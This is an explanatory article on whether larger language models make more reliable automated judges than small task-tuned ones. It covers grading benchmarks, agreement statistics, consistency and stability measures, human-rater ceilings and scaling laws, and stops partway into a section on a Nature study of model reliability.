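# Does model size predict reliability on a narrow assessment task? Small instruction-tuned models and larger general models compared

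## Small tuned models, large general models and narrow assessment tasks

Language models now do much of the marking that people used to do, such as scoring student essays, checking whether a chatbot answered a question correctly, and labelling replies as safe or unsafe. A model in this role is called a judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as using a language model to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against rules, criteria or preferences set beforehand. Much of the everyday work is narrower, with one kind of item, fixed criteria and a handful of permitted outputs. The models available for such a task range from under a billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) to hundreds of billions. The question is whether the larger ones give more reliable verdicts, and whether a small model trained for the one task can match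 them.

### One item, from question to verdict

Grading answers to SimpleQA is a good example of a narrow assessment task. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA as a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. If a chatbot names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too, a simple text search would pass the reply because it contains the right name. The rubric counts it as incorrect, as it does any reply that contradicts the reference, even with a hedge. "I don't know" is graded separately as not attempted.

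To grade the reply automatically, a program combines the rubric, the question, the reference answer and the chatbot's reply into one prompt and sends it to the judge, a language model. The judge may respond with a single letter or with a paragraph of reasoning that ends in a verdict. A parser, which is ordinary code, extracts the verdict, and someone compares it with a human label for the same item. The judge's agreement is how closely its verdicts match the human labels over many items. Researchers often correct this figure for matches that occur by chance, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa.

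The parser that extracts the judge's verdict can change the results. In the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the default grader has the judge reason first and then write "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I". A user who asks for another format must also change the parser's search pattern. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* can read the same verdict either from a structured tool call or by searching for the letters A, B and C. Without a prescribed format, as Gu and colleagues point out, one judge may write "Response 1 is better" and another "The better one is response 1", and a rule that catches one phrasing can miss the other.

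When a judge model's output can't be read, badly designed code can record it as a real verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between pairs of judges, and their code recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as "A". They didn't log how often this happened, so they don't attribute the large accuracy changes they saw to the debates. Small models may have this problem more often if they follow format instructions less reliably. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had to drop a few items for Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, because it kept returning malformed output.

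Wei and colleagues checked 300 of the SimpleQA grader's grades by hand, 100 from each category, and disagreed with two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Fifteen of the 56, more than a quarter, were in fact right, though the 56 were a small share of the 1,000 answers. The two checks used different answers, and a judge's error rate depends a lot on which items it grades.

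Some grading inconsistency comes from the rubric. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) graded each reply ten times with the randomness turned up, then read the replies whose grades varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a chatbot had calculated 180 from a rate of three a minute. The original instructions required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, which left it unclear whether 180 was close enough, and a larger judge model would not have resolved that. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with an explicit range of acceptable values.

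### Scores, choices and labels

Narrow assessment tasks mostly come in one of these forms:

- Scoring one item. The Answer Accuracy metric in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, from a widely used evaluation library, has a judge rate a reply against a reference as 0, 2 or 4. A second prompt swaps the places of reply and reference. The code rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, or keeps the valid one if the other fails to parse. When reply and reference both give 1879 as Einstein's year of birth, two ratings of 4 become a score of 1.
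- Choosing between two. The judge sees, say, two summaries of one article and names the better, sometimes with a tie as a third option. Gu and colleagues report that models agree with people more closely in this form than when they hand out scores. The weak point is position bias, a tendency to favour an option for its place in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the options on a deliberately tricky benchmark, the smallest judge they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs.
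- Giving a yes-or-no label. The question might be whether an article supports a sentence, or whether a reply breaks a rule. Dussert broke each legal criterion into four such questions. In an early version with plain true-or-false outputs, the small judges leaned towards "true", meaning compliant, whatever the reply contained.

SimpleQA's three grades are a close cousin of the yes-or-no label.

### Small, large, general, tuned

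A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number active for each token. In most models these are the same, because every parameter takes part in producing every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its active count is smaller than its total. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count better reflects how much computation each token takes. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore counts as a small model by active parameters and a mid-sized one by total parameters. For many commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the developer has published neither number.

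Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, and gives the model most of its knowledge of language and facts. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples that pair an instruction with the desired response, after which it does what a prompt asks instead of merely continuing the text. Almost any model that people would consider as a judge has had both kinds of training.

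Task tuning uses the same procedure on curated examples of one assessment task, with the item and rubric as the instruction and the right verdict as the response. Gu and colleagues describe the usual method as collecting items with verdicts from people or a strong model such as GPT-4, settling the prompt, and then training, so a small judge often learns from a large one. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether a long answer matches a reference. GPT-4o labelled all the training data twice, and people checked the hard mathematics and the items on which its two labels differed. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that specialised judges are unsuitable outside their specialisation.

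A general model, by contrast, receives the task only in its prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few items with their correct verdicts, without changing the model's parameters. It is unclear how much small models gain from the examples. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found that this kind of guidance helped most judges with 14 billion parameters or more, but that most smaller ones could not use it. In Dussert's test, however, adding five examples per criterion improved three judges of 3.8 to 7 billion parameters by 5 to 12 percentage points. A fourth, with 1.7 billion, did not change overall, though it rose 44 points on one criterion and fell 30 on another. Dussert's test had only 44 usable items, so it is weak evidence against the first paper's finding.

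### Why the choice of model matters

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a small tuned model. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to judge their test set of about 6,100 items, and $20.15 when it reasoned first. The lower price is about a fifth of a cent per verdict, which is trivial for a one-off test. But a million verdicts at that rate cost about $2,100, and a team that judges every reply of a busy chatbot, or uses verdicts as a training signal, can need millions.

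Data rules may keep hospitals, schools and public offices from using large models hosted by outside companies. Dussert wanted to check chatbot replies against European data-protection and AI rules, and argues that sending those replies to an outside company for checking could itself conflict with the rules on international transfers. All four of Dussert's judges therefore ran on a single laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which limited their size. Gu and colleagues also raise reproducibility, because a company can change the model behind its service and the same input may then get a different verdict.

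However, the common assumption that the biggest model is the safest choice has respectable support. Gu and colleagues advise picking a large model with strong reasoning and instruction-following, and *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) found that judge quality rose with model size, as expected.

But size does not protect against every failure. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task as SimpleQA's grader but replaced the reference answer with a false one, so a judge that followed its instructions had to contradict what it had learned in training. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters lost more accuracy than the 7-billion version. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so some strong models cope, but Lee and colleagues found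 no steady improvement with size within the model families whose sizes are public.

### The trend claim and the pair claim

Two claims often appear together in this literature. The trend claim is that size does not predict reliability on a given task. It covers many models, and testing it requires a size sweep, in which models of many sizes judge the same items. The pair claim is that a small tuned model beats a large general one. It concerns two particular models, which differ in both size and training.

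The claim that a small tuned model can beat a larger general one doesn't imply that size fails to predict reliability, and the reverse doesn't follow either. A small tuned model can win even where reliability climbs steeply with size, provided that tuning lifts it far enough above the level its size would predict. If size doesn't predict reliability among general models on some task, a small general model should do about as well as a large one without tuning. Evidence that a small tuned model can beat a larger general one therefore matters most on tasks where size does predict reliability.

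The smallest xVerify model, tuned and with only 0.5 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-4o. On Chen and colleagues' test set, it scored 96.69% on F1 (a measure that balances missed positives against false ones), and GPT-4o scored 96.25%. On items from datasets absent from the training data, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, with 96.03% against 95.29%. Size still helped a little among the tuned models on these unfamiliar items, where the 14-billion version reached 96.53%. The abstract also reports that the smallest model outperforms the 32-billion CompassJudger, but CompassJudger is itself a tuned judge, so this result doesn't show how small tuned models compare with large general ones.

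Small models can also judge well without task tuning. In *SLMJury* (2026), Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 agreed with the reference verdicts 89.55% of the time across eight benchmarks, and the much smaller Phi-4-mini agreed 88.22% of the time. Neither had judge-specific training.

In Dussert's comparison of four models as judges, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, agreed with the reference labels 69.1% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral agreed only 51.5% of the time. Dussert takes this, together with a correlation of −0.39 between size and score, as a sign that "domain-specific calibration" matters more than parameter count. But none of the judges had been tuned on the task. The −0.39, which Dussert calls indicative only, is also based on the scores the models' own replies received, not on their accuracy as judges. The same correlation calculated from the judges'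 agreement rates is about −0.56, but without Mistral it is +0.92. The four models show no clear trend in either direction.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) generalizes from only two pairs of models when it states that model size does not predict performance on its labelling task. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.2 both beat GPT-5.2-pro, but OpenAI has not published the parameter counts of any of the three models.

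Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ran the Answer Accuracy metric with 54 judges, the open ones ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and compared the scores with those of three human annotators. They conclude that size "isn't the determining factor". That is fair near the top of their ranking, where several models of around 30 billion parameters rank level with or above the 405-billion one. But the bottom of the ranking is mostly small models, so size can still predict a good deal about which judges do worst.

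Even within one model family, whether a larger model is more accurate can depend on the test items. Yang and colleagues ran four Qwen3 judges, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on several benchmarks. The smallest judge was 46% accurate on the tricky benchmark and the largest was 68% accurate, but on a broader set of everyday comparisons they scored 78% and 77%.

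## How the reliability of an automatic assessor is measured

Whether size seems to matter can also depend on what a researcher means by reliability, because the word covers three different properties of a judge:

- Agreement, as before, is the match between the judge's verdicts and the reference.
- Consistency is how often the judge repeats its own verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt again.
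- Stability is how often the verdict survives a change that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded instruction, a new layout or a swap in the order of two options.

Only agreement involves a reference. A judge that fails every answer it sees is perfectly consistent and perfectly stable, and also useless.

### Agreement on pass or fail

The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge and the reference give the same verdict. Suppose a teacher, whose verdicts are the reference, and a judge mark the same 100 answers, and each passes 80. If their verdicts match on 86 answers, the judge's accuracy is 0.86. Both pass 73 answers, both fail 13, and each passes seven that the other fails.

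Much of that agreement could be luck. Two markers who each passed 80% of the answers at random would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would match on 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the judge's gain over chance, as a share of the largest gain possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.56. A judge that passes everything matches the teacher on 80 answers, but its chance agreement is also 0.80, so its kappa is 0.

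F1 looks at one label at a time. For the label "pass", precision is the share of the judge's passes that the teacher also passed, and recall is the share of the teacher's passes that the judge also passed. Then F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The choice of label matters a great deal, as the two judges show:

| Measure | Judge that matches on 86 | Judge that passes everything |
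| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "pass" | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| F1 for "fail" | 0.65 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.72 | 0.60 |

F1 on the common label barely distinguishes reliable assessors from unreliable ones. For example, if most replies are safe, a safety judge's F1 on the label "safe" is little help in telling whether the judge catches the unsafe ones.

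Kappa depends on the mix of labels, so it is hard to compare across test sets with different mixes. If teacher and judge each passed 50 answers instead of 80 and still matched on 86, kappa would be 0.72 instead of 0.56. Some researchers therefore fix chance agreement at 1/k, where k is the number of labels. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which evaluates legal simulations, uses this prevalence-adjusted kappa because several of its outcomes are skewed toward one label. With two labels, the adjusted kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it gives 0.60 to the judge that passes everything. The paper treats values from 0.60 to 0.69 as moderate validation only if another chance-corrected measure supports them, a condition that would exclude such a judge.

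If the judge and the human both assign the same single label to every item, kappa is 0/0. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records such cases as 0, so a kappa of 0 in that paper can result from a test set with no variation in its labels as well as from chance-level agreement.

### Agreement on a scale

With ordered scores, a small error is less serious than a large one. In an invented example, a teacher marks ten essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and gives each mark from 2 to 6 to two essays. The judge gives every essay one point less than the teacher did.

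Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 whenever one set is a rising straight-line function of the other, as it is for this judge. Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks, is also 1. But the judge never gives the right mark, so its accuracy is 0, and its kappa of −0.19 is worse than chance.

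Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the paired scores) / (mean squared difference after pairing the scores at random)

For the ten essays the first quantity is 1 and the second is 5, so QWK is 0.80, which is fairly high given that the judge gets every score wrong. The result depends on how varied the essays are. If half of them deserved a 3 and half a 4, and the judge gave them 2s and 3s respectively, the correlation would still be 1 but QWK would drop to 0.33. QWK also falls when a judge bunches its scores in the middle of the scale, which matters for essay scoring.

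Signed bias, the mean of judge score minus human score, is −1 here, so this judge scores too low on average. Mean absolute error is 1, but it ignores the direction of each error. Because the judge is always one point too low, adding a point to every score corrects the scores completely. This is the simplest kind of post-hoc calibration, and a few human-scored essays would be enough to find the correction.

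No single statistic measures all of this. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports both correlations, the mean absolute error, and a kappa for the pass/fail decision alone, because a judge can rank papers well and still pass or fail many of them wrongly.

### Running the same prompt again

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency and agreement on the same items. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters produced 300 responses, three to each of 100 questions on facts, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored every response from 0 to 100. Two general models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (8 and 7 billion parameters), then scored each response three times with the same rubric.

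| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error (points out of 100) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias (points) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The more consistent judge was further from the human scores. Averaging its three runs doesn't help, because it was too generous by about the same amount each time. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain the gap either, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. The 95% intervals for the two judges' correlations overlap widely (0.145 to 0.405 and 0.178 to 0.491), so they don't establish that Qwen ranks responses better, but the intervals for the absolute error do not overlap. LLaMA's correlation was much higher on factual questions (0.592) than on mathematics (0.026), though each subject had only 60 responses. All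 the responses came from one very weak model, and Tiwari tried no larger judge, so the study demonstrates that a judge can be consistent without agreeing closely with human scores, but not how size affects consistency or agreement.

Consistency also depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran fixed prompts five times on 100 samples per model. Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of verdicts) was 0.89 with temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7. Some verdicts change even at temperature 0. When *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) put 200 responses through GPT-5.4-mini twice at that setting, 6% of the stereotyping labels changed, mostly on responses near the cut-off.

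If a judge gives different verdicts on the same item in two runs, at least one verdict is wrong. A judge that changes 6% of its verdicts between runs therefore can't average more than 97% accuracy over the two runs. But a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, as Tiwari's judges show.

### Runs that fail altogether

Most studies of judges drop unreadable or missing output before they compute anything, but *Beyond accuracy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) counted it. The study tested twelve models as tools for medical assessment, though the task was clerical and involved no grading. Each model received a 60-question endocrinology exam and had to list eight details for every question, such as its type, score, chapter and difficulty. Each model did this three times through its ordinary web interface.

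Zhang and colleagues computed accuracy in two ways. Conditional accuracy is the share of delivered answers with all eight details correct. The task success rate is the share of all 60 questions answered with all eight details correct, averaged over three runs, with a failed run scoring zero. Five models had a success rate above 90%, and the other seven were below 70%. Three of the seven (GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) had a conditional accuracy of 100%, but GLM and Kimi each failed one of three runs and Gemini failed two, so their success rates were 66.7%, 66.7% and 33.3%. In a test with one run, any of them could have tied the best model.

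Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability, rather than accuracy, decides which models an institution can use. That fits five of the seven weak models, which lost whole runs or returned very different amounts of output from run to run. It fits the other two less well because they were consistently bad. GPT-5.5 finished every run but got only 25.6% of the questions fully right, mainly because it shortened one of the details, and Qwen 3.7 stopped after five questions every time.

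Some of the failures came from the service around the model, such as a time-out or a refusal to open the file, so they may not recur with the same model on other software. Three runs are also very few, since a model that fails one run in five would pass all three about half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared models by country of origin rather than size, so the study offers no evidence on the effect of parameter count.

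The scoring rules made almost as much difference as the failures did. ByteDance's Doubao scored 72.8% when its answers had to match the key character for character, and 99.4% when the comparison ignored spacing and similar differences.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

A test of stability needs a baseline, because a judge may change its verdict on an unchanged input. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered the layout of ten student essays by adding blank lines, spaces or indents, and separately paraphrased them. Four judges matched the expected score on 35% to 53% of the essays with a new layout, 60% of the paraphrases and only 37.5% of unaltered copies. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disrupts judges' scoring more than rewording does, but the low match rate on unaltered copies makes it unclear whether the layout did any harm. On one of the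 study's two safety benchmarks, paraphrasing did more harm than formatting.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built the baseline into the design. They gave 880 items to 25 judges, with two equivalent wordings of the instruction for each item, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also sent each wording twice. The cost of rewording is then:

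cost = agreement between two runs of the same wording − agreement between the two wordings

The average effect of changing the wording was 0.181 when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and between 0.034 and 0.057 on three tasks with two possible answers. Much of the difference comes from the number of options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into high and low, the effect on coherence fell to 0.074. Many of the changed ratings also moved by only one point. Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both wordings for 84.8% of the summaries, but the QWK between its two sets of ratings was 0.941.

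Bellibatlu and colleagues also report that parameter count doesn't predict stability, on the strength of three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The cost of rewording does indeed have no consistent relation to size. From the smallest model to the largest it rises on coherence (0.168, 0.204, 0.272) and falls on choosing the better response (0.065, 0.050, 0.027), and on the other two tasks it is lowest for the middle model. The underlying agreement rates look quite different. In each cell below, the first number is how often the judge repeated itself on identical wording, and the second is how often its verdict survived rewording:

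| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the statement correct? | 0.912 / 0.852 | 0.930 / 0.888 | 0.996 / 0.952 |
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 0.728 / 0.560 | 0.780 / 0.576 | 0.976 / 0.704 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 0.908 / 0.870 | 0.960 / 0.932 | 0.992 / 0.952 |
| Which response is better? | 0.827 / 0.769 | 0.912 / 0.869 | 0.996 / 0.954 |

Both numbers rise with size on every task. The subtraction hides this because a judge whose verdicts already vary between repeat runs has less agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to interpret any result with a repeat agreement below 0.90, which removes two of the 8-billion-parameter model's four results. The unsubtracted figures are arguably more useful for choosing a judge, since a verdict that changes for no reason is no better than one that changes with the wording.

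Three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, however. In the same test, the similarly small Llama 3 8B gave the same judgement on repeat runs for 98% to 100% of items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a repeat agreement of 0.992 for Qwen3-8B itself under a different set-up, although the model also had the worst position bias of the 21 judges tested.

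Subasic and colleagues found much larger effects than Bellibatlu and colleagues did. They wrote five equivalent versions of each judging prompt and compared five models' verdicts across them. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for repeats of one prompt but averaged 0.40 across the different versions, over the listed judges and tasks (their text also gives a lower overall figure, 0.24). People are sensitive to wording too, but in earlier studies that Subasic and colleagues cite, new instructions lowered human annotators' kappa by only 0.09 to 0.11. Kappa doesn't obviously depend on size among the five judges. Qwen3-VL, with 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both averaged 0.34, while OpenAI's 120-billion GPT-oss averaged 0.44.

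Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, use a stricter measure called reliable@k. A case scores 1 if the model passes all k versions of a request and 0 otherwise, and reliable@k is the average over cases. They ran 46 models on 541 cases of ten prompts each. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4%. For Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%. Larger models generally did better, but in the Qwen3 family the 14-billion-parameter model had a higher reliable@10 than the 32-billion one.

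These drops overstate the effect of wording, because only some of the ten prompts are rephrasings. Others add a requirement or change the task slightly, for instance from at least 400 words to around 450. A large drop would also occur by chance, because a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures must cluster on particular cases. Dong and colleagues tested whether models follow instructions such as word limits, not whether they judge well, so their result applies to judges only by analogy.

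### The human ceiling

Every measure of agreement treats the reference as correct, so a perfect judge loses points wherever the reference is wrong. *TamilEOT* (2026), which concerns speech rather than judging, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. A model with an accuracy much above that would have to reproduce the labellers' errors.

For scores, the ceiling on a judge's expected correlation with the raters' average depends on how many raters there are and how well they agree. If R is the reliability of one rater, roughly the correlation between two raters who score the same items, then the average of k raters has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). The ceiling is the square root of this reliability, unless the judge shares the raters' errors. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculated this ceiling for SummEval, a set of 1,600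 machine-written summaries rated by three experts. For relevance, the reliability was 0.453 for a single expert and 0.713 for the average of all three, which gives a ceiling of about 0.845. For factual consistency, where the experts agreed much more, the ceiling was 0.982. The experts saw one another's first scores before settling on their final ones, which probably made them agree more and raised these ceilings.

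The largest judge in Narayanan's test, with 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.594 with the experts on relevance, while a single expert correlated at 0.595 with the other two. On factual consistency, the same judge reached 0.605 and a single expert reached 0.934. So although its two correlations were nearly identical, the judge was about as good as a person on relevance and far worse on factual consistency.

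For labels, researchers usually compare the kappa between judge and human with the kappa between two humans. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge-human kappa was 0.71 and the human-human kappa was 0.76, so the judge agreed with a human almost as well as another human did. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), the two humans reached only 0.395 on a yes-or-no distinction, and the judge reached 0.405 to 0.469 with them on the same items. The paper attributes the low figures to ambiguous labels, which is plausible, but the comparison covers only 30 items.

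When human kappa is low, a judge can match it and still have a real weakness. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between Llama 3.3 70B and a human on a four-way label, and 0.54 between two humans. The paper suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in the label. But on the items where both humans agreed, which should be clear, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, compared with 84% to 96% for the other labels. Merging the four options into two raised the figure to 85.2%, so the judge had trouble with the finer distinctions even where the humans agreed.

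Noisy labels make it harder to see any effect of size, because judges of very different ability can all score near the same ceiling. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues' smallest and largest judges did equally well on everyday comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote for the better of two replies.

The choice of raters can matter even more than their noise. SummEval also has ratings of the same summaries from five crowdworkers, and Narayanan compared six Qwen2.5 judges, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with both the experts and the crowdworkers. Correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 for the smallest judge to 0.550 for the largest, with a dip at 3 billion. Correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.019 and 0.053 at every size, so the crowd ratings alone would have suggested that size made no difference. The crowdworkers weren't answering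 at random, since each correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of the group, and the usual correction for noisy labels would not have revealed a problem. They seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated, because their scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, while the experts' scores did distinguish the systems.

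## What more parameters improve, and why a single task can break the trend

Narayanan's larger judges generally agreed better with the experts, as most researchers would expect. Larger models predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough to fit a formula. But the formula describes an average over all kinds of text, so it may not predict how well a model will do on a single task such as judging.

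### How much size lowers the average loss

A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted a formula to the average loss at the end of training:

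loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues went on to train on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the data fixed at that amount, the formula gives:

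| | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term, A/N^a | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Loss | 2.036 | 1.937 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 5%. This raises the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from 13.1% to 14.4%. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would lower the loss only another 4%, to 1.853.

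These figures are extrapolations, since the fitted models had at most 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly, partly because they had been rounded and partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658) give a fall of 4.8%, so the effect of size barely changes.

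The correction changes the estimated effect of data much more. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text would close 78% of its gap to the 70-billion one with the original constants, and 43% with the corrected ones. Either way, extra data can partly make up for a lack of parameters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train some small models on far more text than would be best for a fixed training budget, because small models are cheap to run.

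Parameter count doesn't fully determine even the average loss. Chinchilla used the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier and larger model with 280 billion parameters, but was trained on more than four times as much text. It had the lower loss on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large public text collection.

### From average loss to a verdict

A verdict contributes very little to average loss. Suppose a 500-token text ends with a one-letter grade, and a model goes from giving the correct letter a 50% probability to being certain of it. Its average loss falls by 0.69/500, about 0.0014, which is a seventieth of the improvement from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A model can therefore learn to grade with hardly any change in its average loss, and a large drop in that loss may bring no improvement in grading.

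The gains are uneven even between broad kinds of text. Chinchilla's loss on the Pile was lower than Gopher's by 2.7% (on mathematics problems) to 16.5% (on old books). But Chinchilla scored worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Those gaps were 2 to 5 points, and some of the subject tests have only about 100 questions, so chance may explain part of the gaps.

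Scoring each verdict as right or wrong adds a threshold. If a judge picks the more probable of "pass" and "fail", raising the probability of the right verdict from 0.60 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that token from 0.51 to 0.01 but leaves accuracy unchanged. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 hardly affects the loss but corrects the verdict. Steady progress in prediction can therefore look like a plateau or a sudden jump in accuracy, depending on how many items are near the threshold.

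A small model may also know enough already. A judge with the reference answer in its prompt needs to compare two texts, and the rarer facts a larger model has learned help little with that. Size helps much more when the judge must check a claim from memory.

Finally, developers follow pretraining with instruction tuning, and they do this differently for each family. The scaling law covers none of it.

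### One prompt format, seventeen models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, were mainly interested in whether parts of a language model resemble human brain activity. To find out, they gave a pattern puzzle to 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each puzzle shows seven words in a pattern, such as "cup cup cup key cup cup cup", and four options for the eighth (here, "key"). The prompt contained three solved puzzles and no instructions. An answer counted only if the right word was the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary. The table gives the percentage correct on 200 puzzles for most of the models, where "base" means a model without instruction tuning:

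| Model | Parameters (billions) | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 29.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 54.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 51.0 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 70.5 | 77.5 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | not tested | 82.0 |

The base version of Qwen2.5 drops by 20.5 points between 32 and 72 billion parameters, which is too much to attribute to chance with 200 puzzles. Phi-4 beats the 72-billion base model by 28 points with a fifth of the parameters, but this comparison mixes size with training because only Phi-4 has had instruction tuning. Among the tuned models, scores rise with size in both the Qwen and Llama families, and the 72-billion Qwen is ahead of Phi-4. Phi-4 is still unusually good for its size, scoring well above the tuned Qwen model of the same size and level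 with the 70-billion Llama 3.3 (82.5%).

Prompt format affects scores about as much as a large change in model size. When Pinier and colleagues added the chat markers that Llama 3.3 expects, its score rose from 84.5% to 91.0%. Among the base Llama 3.1 models, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 6 points higher than the 8-billion one when the prompt included four answer options. When the options were removed and the models just had to continue the sequence, the 8-billion model scored 91.5% and the 70-billion model 90.0%. The smaller model could evidently do the puzzle but had trouble with the multiple-choice layout.

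Although completing a pattern is a different task from assessment, many judges also have to pick one of a few options and give it as a single token, so a judge's score could easily depend on format in the same way.

### Easy questions and confident errors

Experiments that vary model size on judging tasks are more direct evidence, but the best-known claims about size and reliability come from models that answer questions. The most influential paper is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. It tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience. The published sizes ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters.

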